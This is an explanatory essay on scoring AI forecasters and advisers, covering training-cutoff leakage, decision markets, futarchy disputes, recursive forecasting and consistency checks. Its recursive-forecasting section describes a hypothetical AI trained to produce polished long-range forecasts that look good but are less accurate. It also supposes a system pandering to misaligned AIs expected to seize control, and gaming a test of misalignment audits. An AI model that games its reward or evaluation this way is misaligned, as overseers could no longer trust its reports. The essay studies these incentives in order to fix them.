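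### Cutoffs and models that read only old text

Freezing the documents doesn't remove what the model learned in training. Liptay and colleagues noticed that Claude Opus 4.7, whose training data ran to January 2026, seemed to have information about late 2025 that it shouldn't have had. For the third edition, FutureSearch ran several checks on Claude Opus 5, whose cutoff of May 2026 fell close to the dates of the questions. The model correctly answered none of five questions about May's sporting and political results. That is weak evidence that its training data didn't give away the answers, since a model's forecasts can draw on information it doesn't state when asked. Better evidence is that its lead over other models was no larger on the questions closest to its cutoff.

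The strictest rule is to use only questions that resolved after the model's cutoff. Li, Li and Cong (2026), in *Can LLMs Predict the Future?*, gave six models 3,000 resolved questions from the prediction market Polymarket, without search. On questions that resolved after June 2025, four Claude models scored between 0.183 and 0.192 (lower is better), only slightly better than the score of about 0.216 for always stating the base rate. But according to the paper's list of cutoff dates, three of the four had training data from after June 2025, so the test was clean only for the oldest, Claude Opus 4.1, which scored 0.183. It did worse, at 0.211, on earlier questions, whose answers it could have memorised. Most of these markets were probably too obscure for the model to remember, unlike the Metaculus questions in *Simulated Ignorance Fails*.

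Testing models only on events after their training cutoffs leaves very little history to use. The best models have the most recent cutoffs, so only a few months of events remain, and the questions from those months are mostly short-range.

To test a model on older events, researchers have to train one only on text written before them. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) presents TypewriterLM, a 7.24-billion-parameter model trained only on text from up to 1913. Its makers measured the probability it assigned to descriptions of 2,344 events between 1700 and 2025. It assigned lower probabilities to events after 1913, while a modern model of similar size assigned about the same probability to events from every period. This suggests that little later text got into TypewriterLM's training data, though it doesn't show that the model can forecast.

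*Time Machine Experiments* (2026) describes a larger model, Talkie, which has 13 billion parameters and was trained on 260 billion tokens (word fragments) of English from before 1930. Its makers scanned old pages with conventional software, because modern AI tools can insert present-day facts when they misread a page. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026) lists others, including Ranke-4B, with cutoffs from 1913 to 1946, and ChronoGPT, which has a version for each year from 1999 to 2024. He, Lv and colleagues (2025), in *Instruction Tuning Chronologically Consistent Language Models*, built chat models of this kind for finance research. They describe the models' accuracy as a conservative lower bound on what can be predicted without leakage.

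### Do past scores predict live ones?

Wildman and colleagues reported that agents' results were comparable on past questions and on questions that were still open, and FutureSearch says agents rank similarly on both. FutureSearch's combined system leads Bench to the Future 3. In live contests, it ranked second of 284 bots in Metaculus's summer tournament, almost level with the winner, and 32nd of 588 entries on ForecastBench. In four of Metaculus's two-week contests that began in October and November 2026, it placed between 7th and 17th in fields of 304 to 561.

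A good score on past events seems to identify a strong forecaster, but it doesn't reliably identify the best one. Most of the evidence comes from FutureSearch, which sells the forecaster and built the benchmark used to tune it. The company warns of overfitting and treats live tournaments as the definitive test. FABench and ForecastGym are too new to have live results for comparison. Models trained only on old text can't provide live results either, because they have no information about the present.

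A more convincing study would rank a dozen systems from different makers on past questions, then test whether the ranking held on live questions over the following year.

### From forecasts to strategy

Questions about past events can test some of the judgement that strategists need. Liptay and colleagues had expert forecasters review 130 questions on which Claude Opus 4.6 had done badly, and the experts found serious errors of strategic reasoning in 24. For example, a Nigerian lecturers' union on a two-week warning strike threatened that the next strike would be total. The model gave a 72% chance of a new strike by the end of the year, but none followed. FutureSearch's combined system gave 30%, because talks had made progress on five of the union's seven demands and the union usually allowed the government some time after a warning strike.

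In another case, a Brazilian environmental bill passed the lower house after the model gave it a 30% chance and the other system gave it 70%. The model's estimate was low because leaders had repeatedly scheduled votes that never took place, while the other system's was higher because Brazil was about to host the UN climate summit and would want an achievement to present there.

These errors are relevant to strategic advice because a strategist has to judge how seriously to take a threat and what a government really wants. But Liptay and colleagues gave the experts only cases where the model had scored badly. A sensible forecast can look foolish after an unlikely outcome, and the selection also left out cases where the model reasoned badly but scored well by luck.

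A strategic adviser has to recommend an action as well as forecast what others will do. Suppose an examiner wants to know how well an AI system would have advised Sir Edward Grey, the British foreign secretary, on the morning of 24 July 1914. Four weeks earlier an assassin had killed the heir to the Austro-Hungarian throne. The previous evening Austria-Hungary had given Serbia 48 hours to accept a list of harsh demands. Grey could propose mediation and keep Britain uncommitted, or immediately warn Germany that Britain would fight if Germany attacked France.

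The system may see what Grey could have seen, such as newspapers and the telegrams that had reached the Foreign Office by that morning. It may not see the promise of support that Germany had privately given Austria-Hungary in early July. The examiner shouldn't rely on the collections of telegrams that historians published later, because historians chose the ones that turned out to matter. The system should also get the routine telegrams and news of the crisis in Ireland that was occupying the cabinet. It should also be asked about crises that didn't lead to war, such as the dispute the previous winter over a German general's command in Constantinople. Otherwise, a question about July 1914 would itself suggest that something terrible happened.

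The system would then have to make predictions such as these:

| Prediction on 24 July 1914 | Outcome |
|---|---|
| Serbia will accept every demand by the deadline | No |
| Austria-Hungary will declare war on Serbia by 31 July | Yes, on 28 July |
| Russia will order general mobilisation by 31 July | Yes, on 30 July |
| Germany will declare war on France by 7 August | Yes, on 3 August |
| German troops will enter Belgium by 7 August | Yes, on 4 August |

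All five questions resolve within two weeks, but they are so closely linked that together they are not much more informative than a single question about whether there would be a general war. An adviser who gave that war a 10% chance would get a Brier penalty of 0.81, and one who gave it 60% would get 0.16. Suppose the examiner uses five crises, of which only this one led to a general war, and each adviser gives the same answer every time. The 10% adviser averages 0.17 and the 60% adviser 0.32. The first gets the better score despite giving only a 10% chance to the war that killed millions, because the Brier score doesn't weight outcomes by how much they matter.

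None of these predictions shows which policy Grey should have chosen. He proposed mediation, and gave Germany a serious warning only on 29 July. The German chancellor then pressed Austria-Hungary to negotiate, without success. This is some evidence that a British warning could influence Germany, but by then Austria-Hungary had declared war. A warning on 24 July might have prevented the declaration, or it might have encouraged Russia and France to take a harder line, as Grey feared. An adviser who recommended the early warning can't claim to be right merely because Grey's policy ended in war.

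A suitable system to test is also hard to find. A modern model's training data includes how the July 1914 crisis ended, and instructing the model to ignore the outcome works worst on events like this. TypewriterLM was not trained on the outcome, but it is far weaker than the systems a government would consult today, so if it gave bad advice, that would be little evidence that those systems would too.

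Even with a suitable system, there are too few past cases to test it on. As Bosse and colleagues point out, each question gives only one draw from the possible outcomes. If the true chance of war in each crisis were 70%, a test would need about 660 independent crises to have an 80% chance of showing that a forecaster who says 70% is better than one who says 60%. There have been far fewer crises than that between great powers.

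Business decisions offer more cases. When touchscreen phones replaced phones with keyboards, many manufacturers faced the same choice within a few years, and they chose differently. An examiner could give each firm's public reports to a 2006 version of a model like ChronoGPT and compare its advice with what happened to firms that followed each course. But the firms that switched early also differed from the rest in money, engineers and management, so their results don't show what switching would have done for the others.

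## Conditional forecasts and decision markets

A phone manufacturer that switched to touchscreens never found out how its keyboard phones would have sold. Most strategic advice leaves a gap like this, because it compares several options and the client takes only one. Suppose two advisers both give a drug a 60% chance of approval if a company develops it alone. If the company finds a partner, one adviser gives it 40% and the other 80%, so they recommend opposite courses. If the company goes alone, both advisers get the same score whatever happens. They disagreed only about a partnership that never existed, and no outcome can score those forecasts. (Tetlock and colleagues rescored old forecasts as if history had gone differently, but they had to assume the alternative histories.)

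### Choosing a nominee

Even a correct forecast for each option can be bad advice. Scott Alexander gives the example of Democrats who ask an AI forecaster whether Gavin Newsom or Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez would be more likely to win the presidency. The system might reason that the party would nominate Ocasio-Cortez, a socialist, only in an economic crisis, when voters would blame the Republicans. It would then give her a 90% chance if nominated and Newsom 50%, even if he were the stronger candidate in a crisis and outside one. These illustrative numbers show how that can happen:

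| Nominee | Chance in a crisis (30% likely) | Chance otherwise (70% likely) | Chance if the party chooses this nominee regardless |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newsom | 95% | 50% | 63.5% |
| Ocasio-Cortez | 90% | 40% | 55% |

If the party nominates her only in a crisis and him otherwise, the correct conditional forecasts of winning are 90% for her and 50% for him. Both would be perfectly calibrated over many such elections, so the problem would never show up in a track record. But a party that always nominated her because of these forecasts would cut its chance of winning from 63.5% to 55%.

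Statisticians write P(win | nominate) for the chance of winning in the situations where the nomination happens, and P(win | do(nominate)) for the chance of winning if someone makes it happen. The two can differ even when the nomination is only loosely linked to a crisis. If the party nominated her in 60% of crises and 20% of other years, the conditional forecasts would be 68% for her and 58% for him, so the weaker candidate would still be ahead.

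An adviser can avoid this mistake by forecasting each nominee separately with and without a crisis. A judge can then score one of the four forecasts. This method works only for influences the adviser thinks to list. The client can instead ask for the causal probability. FutureSearch added this option to its AI forecaster after Alexander showed the company his example, but nobody can fully grade the answers.

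### Deciding by market

In 1999 the economist Robin Hanson proposed using betting markets to compare options. He later used the name "futarchy" for a form of government in which voters would choose the goals and market prices would determine the policies. Open Philanthropy (2014) describes how an aid organisation could use such markets to choose between projects such as water purification. For each project, traders would bet on how much deaths in the region would fall if the organisation funded it. The organisation would fund the most promising project, then cancel the bets on the others and return the money.

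The computer scientists Abraham Othman and Tuomas Sandholm showed in 2010 that cancelling those bets gives traders a reason to lie. *Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making* (Chen, Kash and colleagues, 2014) illustrates the problem with a company choosing between solar and wind power. The market gives solar a 67% chance of profit and wind 40%. The last expert to trade agrees about wind but thinks solar's chance is only 33%. The market pays her for improving its forecasts, measured here by the fall in the Brier penalty.

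If she reports honestly, the company chooses wind, and she earns nothing because she didn't improve the wind forecast. If she instead reports honestly on solar but claims that wind has no chance, the company chooses solar, and she can expect to earn (0.67 − 0.33)², or about 0.11, for correcting the solar forecast. Her lie leaves the company with a 33% chance of profit instead of 40%. She has no stake in solar power and only wants the company to choose the project whose forecast she improved most.

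Even without a market, an adviser with a track record to protect faces a similar temptation, because she can get a better score by steering the client towards a worse project. Suppose one project has a 5% chance of success and another has 50%. If she reports both chances honestly, the client takes the second, and her expected Brier penalty is 0.25. If she claims that the second is hopeless, the client takes the first, which is almost certain to fail, and her expected penalty falls to about 0.05.

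### Choosing at random, and what it costs

Chen, Kash and colleagues, in *Decision Markets With Good Incentives*, found a way to remove this temptation. The client gives every option some chance of selection, draws one at random, and divides each expert's score by the probability of the option drawn. If option a has probability dₐ and its unscaled expected score is sₐ, the expert expects

Σ dₐ × (sₐ / dₐ) = Σ sₐ.

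The selection probabilities cancel, so a trader gains nothing by influencing them. Honest forecasting provably cannot be every trader's best strategy if any option has no chance of being selected.

Suppose the energy company takes the project with the better forecast 95% of the time and the other 5% of the time. The expert's expected rewards become:

| Expert's report | Company always takes the favourite | Company chooses at random and rescales |
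|---|---|---|
| Honest about both | 0 | 0.11 |
| Says wind has no chance | 0.11 | −0.05 |

The lie now lowers her expected score by 0.4², or 0.16, because she has made the wind forecast worse and the company might still choose wind. Chen and colleagues compare the client to a teaching assistant who can mark only one question on each exam. Students will neglect any question they know the assistant won't mark. To prevent this, the assistant must give every question some chance of being marked, and give extra weight to those marked rarely.

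Choosing at random means sometimes taking the worse option. In this example, a profitable energy project is worth $100 million, so wind is worth $6.7 million more than solar on average, and the largest payment to experts before rescaling is $10,000.

| Chance of taking the worse project | Average loss from taking it | Largest payment to experts |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | $667,000 | $100,000 |
| 5% | $333,000 | $200,000 |
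| 1% | $67,000 | $1 million |
| 0.1% | $6,700 | $10 million |

Lowering the chance of choosing a bad option raises the largest possible payment. A company with a budget of $100,000 would have to give every option at least a 10% chance, so it couldn't run such a market on more than ten options. Experts whose forecasts turn out badly would owe money on the same scale. *Implementing Securities Based Decision Markets with Stochastic Decision Rules* (Wang, 2020) describes an insurance scheme that passes the market creator's risk to a third party.

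A harder problem is getting clients to actually choose the worse option some of the time. Chen and colleagues imagine a manager who uses a market to decide which of two software developers to hire. They concede that nobody would believe a promise to sometimes hire the slower one, and without that belief, experts have no reason to be honest. A government choosing between war and peace should not accept even a 1% chance of taking the worse option to keep its advisers honest.

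A client who wants only a recommendation can avoid choosing at random by paying one expert according to the result. If the energy company pays her $10,000 when the project she recommends is profitable, she expects $4,000 from recommending wind and $3,333 from solar, so she recommends wind. *The Behavioral Credibility Trilemma* (2026) cites a later proof that when a report determines the decision, the client can get an honest estimate only of how good the recommended option is. The energy company could learn that wind is the best option and has a 40% chance of being profitable, but not how far behind solar is.

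### The dispute over causal answers

The market may repeat the mistake in the nominee example even if every trader is honest. *Prediction Markets are Confounded* made this objection to futarchy in 2015, and it drew lively debate ten years later. *Futarchy's fundamental flaw*, by the blogger Dynomight, describes a market on what a company's share price would be if its chair fired the chief executive. Traders may think a replacement would do slightly better. But if the chair might secretly want to ruin the chief executive, a firing would also suggest that the chair will harm the company in other ways. The share price conditional on a firing could then be lower, even though the firing itself would help.

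Dynomight uses an example with two coins to argue that this problem remains even if the market itself makes the decision, which some people had hoped would solve it. Coin A lands heads 60% of the time. Coin B has a 59% chance of always landing heads and a 41% chance of always landing tails. Traders buy contracts that pay $1 for heads. When trading closes, the organiser flips the coin with the higher price and refunds bets on the other. A trader should pay more for B, although A is slightly more likely to land heads, because traders may learn which kind of coin B is before trading closes. If B always lands heads, it will have the higher price and the contract will pay $1. If it always lands tails, it will have the lower price and the trader will get a refund.

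A user of the forecasting site Manifold ran this experiment and, a day before the market closed, revealed whether B always landed heads. According to *Manifold becomes a battleground for a long-standing debate*, B's price rose to about 90% before the reveal. That price was a badly wrong estimate of B's chance of heads, but the final decision rule was good. The organiser could flip B if it always landed heads and A if it didn't, which gives an 84% chance of heads, compared with 60% for choosing A at the start.

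One reader of Dynomight's essay argued that this is generally true, because refunds inflate the prices of options that are unlikely to win, but traders stop overpaying once an option might actually be chosen. Dynomight answered with a version in which the market may close on any day and is equally likely to close before or after the revelation. B's fair price is then about 74 cents, so the organiser flips B whenever the market closes first. When B's chance is 59%, this is only slightly worse than flipping the coin with a 60% chance. But if B's chance were 45%, its fair price would still be 62 cents, and the organiser would still choose it over the 60% coin.

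In *Futarchy's Minor Flaw*, Hanson accepts that prices are biased in both versions, but argues that the bias arises only when new information arrives after traders set prices and someone uses it to decide. His remedy is to run a fresh market just before each possible decision, with "wait" as one of the options. He also wants people with inside information to trade, so that prices reflect what they know. These are good answers for decisions on a fixed timetable, but they are less help to a board that must react overnight to a scandal, or whose members can't legally trade on what they know.

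Alexander's *Mantic Monday* (January 2026) suggests a second layer of markets that predict what the first layer's prices will be on the day before the decision. For example, he imagines a 25% chance that the United States strikes oil before an election.

| | No oil (75%) | Oil (25%) | Ordinary conditional market | Second-layer market |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Growth under Democrats | 5% | 10% | 5.3% | 6.25% |
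| Growth under Republicans | 2% | 7% | 3.9% | 3.25% |
| Chance that Republicans win | 50% | 90% | | |

The Democrats' policies add three percentage points of growth with or without oil. The ordinary market shows a gap of only 1.4 points, because a Republican win is evidence of oil. Everyone will know about the oil by the eve of the election, so the second layer shows the full three-point gap. Alexander admits that a bias would remain if voters were responding to something that traders still couldn't see.

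*Futarchy is parasitic on what it tries to govern*, a later essay, argues that traders can create this kind of bias themselves. In its example, a market decides whether to build a giant bronze bull in New York as a monument to prosperity. Suppose good and bad times are equally likely, good times add 0.5 to national welfare, and the bull subtracts 0.05. If traders believe the market will approve the bull in 80% of good times and 20% of bad times, they will expect welfare to be 0.25 higher with the bull than without it. The market would then approve a harmful project because approval is a sign of good times.

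Hanson would answer that traders learn nothing new from approval if prices already reflect everything they know. The essay replies that each trader knows only a little and learns from what the others do. It shows that such a belief could sustain itself, but not that this would happen often.

In *Decision Selection Bias*, Hanson also suggested randomly rejecting about 5% of the proposals that a market would otherwise approve. Randomizing a few decisions does little to reduce the bias if ordinary decisions still count towards the bets. In the bull example, deciding 5% of cases by coin flip would only shrink the bull's apparent benefit from 0.25 to 0.235, and eliminating the apparent benefit would take coin flips in 83% of cases.

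Another design settles bets only when a coin flip made the decision, but the essay shows how this can make manipulation profitable. If 1% of decisions were made by coin flip and officials followed the higher price in 80% of the others, a bad contractor could risk up to 158 times the value of a government contract to raise its own price and still expect a profit, because it would rarely lose the money.

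Chen and colleagues' payout rule both rewards causal knowledge and lets people act on it, so the essay goes too far in concluding that no rule can. Under their rule, a buyer of coin B could no longer count on a refund if the coin always landed tails, because the organiser would still flip it 5% of the time and multiply the buyer's loss by 20. This makes the contract worth exactly 59 cents. In the contractor example, multiplying the payouts by 200 would cut the amount the contractor could profitably risk from 158 times the contract's value to 0.8 times. Dynomight's more careful theorem covers only markets that cancel bets below a certain price. Dynomight accepts that fixes exist but says each has a drawback.

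There is little evidence from real decisions. In the mid-2000s, Ford ran markets on whether new car features would interest customers if the company tested them. Prices in the low and middle range were far too optimistic. The bronze bull essay suggests that traders took a decision to test a feature as a sign that it was good. Traders may instead have expected refunds, since some features never reached customers. On Manifold, a market that chose moves in rock-paper-scissors beat a human four rounds to three, but random play would do about as well.

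Some crypto projects already let markets decide on proposals by comparing a token's expected price with and without each proposal. *Futarchy is insecure without a trusted gatekeeper* describes ways a proposer can raise the expected price under approval without adding matching value, and concludes that people still have to screen the proposals. So these projects still need advisers whose judgement someone has to check.

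### When a forecast changes the outcome

Published forecasts can also influence events directly. *Carroll Mechanisms* (2026) gives the example of voters who respond to election predictions. Or suppose an embassy has an 80% chance of being attacked without guards and a 10% chance with them, and the government will send guards only if the published forecast is above 70%. No published forecast can then be accurate, because a forecast above 70% lowers the chance to 10%, and any other forecast leaves it at 80%.

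An adviser who announces an 80% chance of an attack on an embassy expects a Brier penalty of 0.58, because her warning will bring guards who will probably prevent the attack. If she announces 70%, no guards arrive and her expected penalty is only 0.17. The Brier score is proper when the forecast doesn't affect the event, but here she expects a better score if she leaves the embassy unprotected.

Forecasts can also be self-fulfilling. If an adviser says a bank has a 5% chance of failing, depositors may stay calm, and the chance may be 5%. If she says 98%, they may withdraw their money and raise the chance to 98%. Both forecasts are calibrated, but the second has a lower expected penalty (0.02 against 0.05), so an adviser who cared only about her score would announce 98% and cause a bank run.

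The embassy's adviser could instead forecast an 80% chance of an attack without guards and a 10% chance with them. Once the guards arrive, a judge can score only the second forecast. An alarmist who gives the same forecasts for a guarded embassy that was never in danger will seem to have saved lives and will have just as good a record.

### Comparisons that can be scored

A randomised trial lets a judge score forecasts for both options. If an aid organisation can't afford to purify the water in every village, it can choose the villages by lottery. Beforehand, the adviser forecasts the death rate with and without the project, and both forecasts eventually resolve. Such trials must be large. If the project cuts child deaths from 5% to 4%, each group needs about 6,700 children for an 80% chance of detecting the difference, and more if the lottery selects whole villages. The result applies most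 directly to similar places.

Organisations that make many similar decisions can routinely use small lotteries. A funder could accept the best applications, reject the worst, and draw 20 winners at random from 60 borderline cases. The funder loses little by doing this, because it can't tell which borderline projects are better anyway. Chen and colleagues' rule would multiply forecast scores by 3 for winners and 1.5 for losers, which is much more manageable than multiplying by 20. The adviser would have to forecast something observable for both groups, such as whether the team has a working prototype in three years.

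*Decision Market Based Learning For Multi-agent Contextual Bandit Problems* (2022) simulated repeated decisions by several software agents, each with part of the relevant information. The agents learned from rescaled scores to make good joint decisions, and learned as efficiently as a single agent with all the information. Real funders make far fewer decisions than the simulated agents did, and wait years for the results.

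Even when a decision happens only once, a judge can score predictions about the intermediate effects of the chosen option. Suppose an adviser recommends that a company build wind power rather than solar because she expects permits within 18 months and low maintenance costs. If the permits take four years, her reasoning was wrong, even if rising electricity prices later make the project profitable. If both predictions come true, the company has some evidence that she understands wind power, but no evidence that solar would have been worse.

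She should therefore also make predictions about solar that will resolve no matter what the company does, such as the price of panels in two years or the profits of a rival's solar farm. The rival's farm will have a different site and managers, so the comparison is imperfect, but it still tests the half of her advice that the company's own results can't.

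## Recursive forecasting and other scores given before the outcome

The price of solar panels in two years gives the company early evidence about its adviser, but many long-range forecasts provide no such evidence. A donor who asks in 2026 whether colds will halve by 2040 can't wait 14 years to learn which adviser to trust, and a developer can't wait that long to train an AI system on such questions. *AlphaBet* (2026), a paper on training AI forecasters, describes 3,965 training forecasts with a median horizon of eight days. Accuracy on near-term questions is a doubtful substitute, since it revealed little about long-run views in the 2022 tournament. Several methods instead score the long-range forecast itself before anyone knows the outcome.

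### Predicting the next forecast

*Recursive forecasting*, Arun's April 2026 post for Redwood Research, describes a hypothetical AI system called Requiem that forecasts superbly up to a month ahead. Its three-month forecasts come with more polished reasoning but turn out worse. During training, its developers always rewarded it soon after it answered, so they could check short forecasts against events but scored longer ones using another model's immediate judgment. Requiem therefore learned to write long-range forecasts that look good. It may be able to forecast accurately three months ahead, but its training never rewarded it for doing so.

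Arun's remedy is to replace the long forecast with a chain of short ones, in which the system predicts its own next forecast. Here is the chain for an election on 7 November, with illustrative numbers.

| Date | What the system predicts | Forecast | Compared with | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 August | Its forecast on 7 September | 60% | 55% | 0.0025 |
| 7 September | Its forecast on 7 October | 55% | 70% | 0.0225 |
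| 7 October | Whether the candidate will win | 70% | She wins (100%) | 0.09 |

Each penalty is the squared difference between the two numbers and arrives within about a month. For colds, a yearly chain would run from 2026 to 2039, with the first score in 2027.

The argument that honest forecasts earn the best expected score works backwards from the election. A proper scoring rule compares the October forecast with the actual result, so the system does best by stating what it believes. In September it has to predict its October forecast, and the guess with the smallest expected squared error is the average of the forecasts it expects. If it thinks October's polls are equally likely to lead it to 70% or 40%, it should answer 55%. That is also its own estimate of the candidate's chances, if the October forecast will be honest. The same argument covers August, so a system that cares only about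 next month's reward still has reason to give an honest three-month forecast. The system might try to improve its score by predicting a mistake that its later self will make, but Arun replies that the later self will have every incentive to avoid the mistake if it is equally able to spot it.

The method closely resembles temporal difference learning, a standard way of training AI systems. With no rewards along the way, each estimate moves a fraction α of the distance towards the next one:

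new estimate = old estimate + α × (next estimate − old estimate).

With α = 0.1, the August forecast of 60% becomes 59.5%. Temporal difference learning is meant to make a system more capable, whereas Arun mainly wants to draw out an ability that the system already has. Explaining the scoring rule to the system might be enough to do this, even before any training.

Arun reports no experiments, so this is still only an argument. *Forecast-Dojo* (2026) offers one way to test it. Its AI agents make a series of dated forecasts about the same past event, with or without notes from their earlier attempts, and researchers can choose how to reward each forecast.

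### What the chain can't correct

A shared preference can have a growing effect along the chain. Suppose every version of the system has a preference for optimistic answers strong enough to add five percentage points to its forecast, and predicts that the others do the same. The 2039 forecast about colds is then five points too high. The 2038 version predicts that number and adds another five, and so on back to 2026, when a forecast that should have been 7% is 77%. Arun notes that such a bias grows linearly under the Brier score and exponentially under the logarithmic score. Training should reduce it, because each forecast would be visibly higher than the next.

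Comparing each forecast with the next one doesn't reveal an error that stays the same size. Suppose the right probability is 7%, but the system sincerely believes it is 40% and repeats that forecast every year. It will get 13 perfect scores in a row, and the first real penalty will come in 2040. Arun accepts that the final comparison with the actual outcome is essential, because otherwise the system could predict anything as long as its later forecasts agreed. Chains of forecasts that end within months could teach the system to avoid such errors, but only if what it learns carries over to questions about 2040.

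The method also depends on who controls the rewards. If the system expects misaligned AIs to seize control before 2040, it may give the answers it thinks those AIs will reward. Arun therefore recommends the method mainly for events that resolve well before any takeover. The final measurement can also be flawed. Suppose developers ask which technique for auditing AIs will work best, and measure this on models they have deliberately made misaligned. The system then has an incentive to name the technique that does best on those models, even if that technique would miss real misalignment.

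### How much should a forecast move?

The penalties in the election chain are the squares of the system's revisions, and mathematics sets a limit on how large these should be on average. Augenblick and Rabin (2019), in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating*, show that for a rational forecaster

expected sum of squared revisions = expected fall in p(1 − p).

The quantity p(1 − p) measures the forecaster's uncertainty, which falls to zero once she knows the answer. The squared revisions of a system that starts at 60% should therefore total 0.24 on average by the time the result is known. The example's total was 0.115, which is not unusual for a single chain.

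The proof needs one line of algebra. For a revision from p to p′,

(p′ − p)² − [p(1 − p) − p′(1 − p′)] = (2p − 1)(p − p′).

A rational forecaster can't expect to revise upwards or downwards on average, because she would have done so already. The average of p′ is therefore p, so the right-hand side averages zero.

Two coin tosses illustrate the rule. The chance of two heads starts at 25%. If the first coin lands tails, the chance drops to zero and stays there, so the squared revisions total 1/16. If it lands heads, the chance rises to 50% and then goes to 0% or 100%, for a total of 5/16. The average total is 3/16, or 0.25 × 0.75.

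Augenblick and Rabin applied the test to 3,408 volunteers from the Good Judgment Project and found that their forecasts moved 20% more than their gains in certainty justified. Among the more active volunteers, excess movement in the first half of the year correlated at 0.71 with excess movement in the second half. This suggests that moving too much is a lasting habit, but it doesn't show that the people who did so were less accurate. An algorithm's forecasts of baseball games during play moved about 7% too little, yet they were well calibrated.

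The test also misses a wrong starting point. In simulations with 100 series of forecasts each, it flagged forecasters 62% of the time when they gave new evidence too much weight, but only 6% of the time when they updated correctly from a starting forecast of 60% instead of the correct 50%. Chance alone would flag 5%.

*Martingale Score* (2025) applies a related test to language models, checking whether a model's starting probability predicts the direction of its revision. If a model usually moves from 70% to 80% as it reasons, and from 30% to 20%, its revisions are reinforcing its initial view. The slope of revision against starting probability is then 0.5, when it should be zero. *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* (2026) applies both this test and the belief-movement test to AI agents. Both measure how a forecaster handles evidence, but a forecaster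 who handles it well can still be wrong for years if little evidence arrives.

### Contradictions between forecasts

Forecasts made on the same day can also contradict each other. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an AI system that assigns both the Democrats and the Republicans a 60% chance of winning the same presidential election. If the system were willing to trade at those odds, a trader could sell it two contracts for 60 cents each, one that pays $1 if the Democrats win and one that pays $1 if the Republicans win. The trader would collect $1.20 and pay out at most $1.

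Paleka and colleagues measure inconsistency by the profit a trader could guarantee in a market based on the logarithmic score. If a system gives an event probability a and its opposite probability b, the guaranteed profit is

−2 ln(√(a(1 − b)) + √((1 − a)b)).

Forecasts of 50% and 60% add up to ten points more than 100%. They yield 0.01, which counts as a failed check. Forecasts of 89% and 1% also miss 100% by ten points, but they yield 0.057, because ten points matter more near 0% and 100%.

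The researchers ran ten kinds of consistency check on AI forecasters built from eight language models from 2024. They compared each forecaster's inconsistency with its Brier score on resolved questions. A positive correlation means less consistent forecasters were less accurate. The last row shows how strongly errors on MMLU, the set of exam questions, correlated with the same Brier scores.

| Measure | Questions from forecasting sites | Questions from news articles |
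|---|---|---|
| Chance of A × chance of B given A = chance of both | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| An event and its opposite add up to 100% | 0.60 | −0.36 |
| Same answer when the question is reworded | 0.57 | 0.13 |
| All ten checks combined | 0.62 | 0.49 |
| Errors on MMLU | 0.55 | 0.38 |

Conditional probabilities gave the best signal on both sets of questions. A second measure of inconsistency raised the combined correlations to 0.85 and 0.66. But the comparison on news questions included only 12 forecasters, so the 95% confidence interval around 0.49 runs from about −0.1 to 0.8. Better models also tend to be better at everything, and an exam unrelated to forecasting did almost as well as the combined checks on the first measure.

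A forecaster who knows nothing can also pass several of the checks, including the one for opposites, by answering 50% to every question. When Paleka and colleagues adjusted a model's forecasts to remove contradictions, the forecasts became more consistent on the targeted checks but not reliably more accurate. They have also written 3,000 checks on questions that resolve by 2028. These can expose contradictions in long-range forecasts now, but nobody yet knows whether consistency still correlates with accuracy at that range.

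A contradiction between forecasts is hard to correct because it doesn't show which one is wrong. Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026), in *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, imagine a system that gives a candidate a 40% chance of winning by at least one point and a 50% chance of winning by at least five. The smallest correction makes both 45%. If the true chances are 50% and 40%, both forecasts improve. If they are 40% and 30%, the first forecast was already right and the correction makes it worse.

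Yuan and colleagues trained a small model to read a cluster of related forecasts and the reasoning behind each, then revise the forecasts together. They compared the model with simpler methods on 1,587 questions from ForecastBench. Negative numbers are improvements.

| Method | Change in Brier score | Change in violations of "must add up to 100%" |
|---|---|---|
| Trained model | −9.3% | −86% |
| Trained model, no reward for consistency | −9.7% | −52% |
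| Trained model, can't see the reasoning | −2.7% | −82% |
| Average of ten separate runs | −6.6% | −42% |
| Smallest correction that removes contradictions | −2.8% | −100% |
| GPT-5.1, told to make the forecasts consistent | +4.0% | −100% |

Taking away the reward for consistency did not measurably change accuracy (p = 0.70), while hiding the reasoning removed most of the gain. The least accurate of these methods tied for most consistent. Consistent forecasts are easier to act on, but their consistency is weak evidence that they are right.

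### Predicting another group's answer

Reciprocal scoring judges forecasts against other people's forecasts instead of the outcome. In *Reciprocal Scoring*, Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021) divide forecasters with strong records into two teams that can't communicate, and pay each person for being close to the other team's median. A forecaster who expects the other team to research the question and aim for the truth does best by doing the same. *Mantic Monday 11/15* describes accuracy as the stable "Schelling point", meaning the answer people converge on when they can't communicate.

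Because the method does not need an outcome, it can score answers to causal questions, which conditional forecasts do not settle. For example, the organisers can ask how many people will die if the government imposes a mask mandate immediately and how many will die without one, and score both answers today.

People could also agree on a lazy answer. Karger and colleagues imagine Anna, Bob and Charlie forecasting how many people pandemics will kill in the next century. They win the prize whenever their answers match, so they could all say zero, or 100 million after a quick search, or 500 million after serious modelling. The lazy solutions disappear if everyone knows that one of the three will do the serious modelling regardless, and expects such modelling to lead to the same number. The second assumption is least plausible on contested questions, where careful people reach different answers.

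In the first of two studies, 1,284 people forecast ten quantities about four weeks ahead, such as the oil price and the number of COVID-19 deaths in India. The researchers randomly assigned them to groups that were offered prizes for accuracy, for matching a panel of superforecasters, or by lottery. The table shows each group's median error, relative to the lottery group's average and measured in standard deviations (lower is better).

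| Group | Median error |
|---|---|
| Prize by lottery | −0.34 |
| Prize for matching superforecasters | −0.52 |
| Prize for accuracy | −0.53 |
| Superforecasters | −0.87 |

People who tried to match the panel's estimates did about as well as those who tried to match the truth, and both groups did better than the lottery group. On a second measure, which used each person's full range of estimates, the group matching the panel did slightly worse than the group matching the truth (p = 0.03). This is good evidence that reciprocal scoring motivates people. But anyone can expect a careful panel to come close to next month's oil price, so matching the panel and finding the truth were nearly the same task on these questions.

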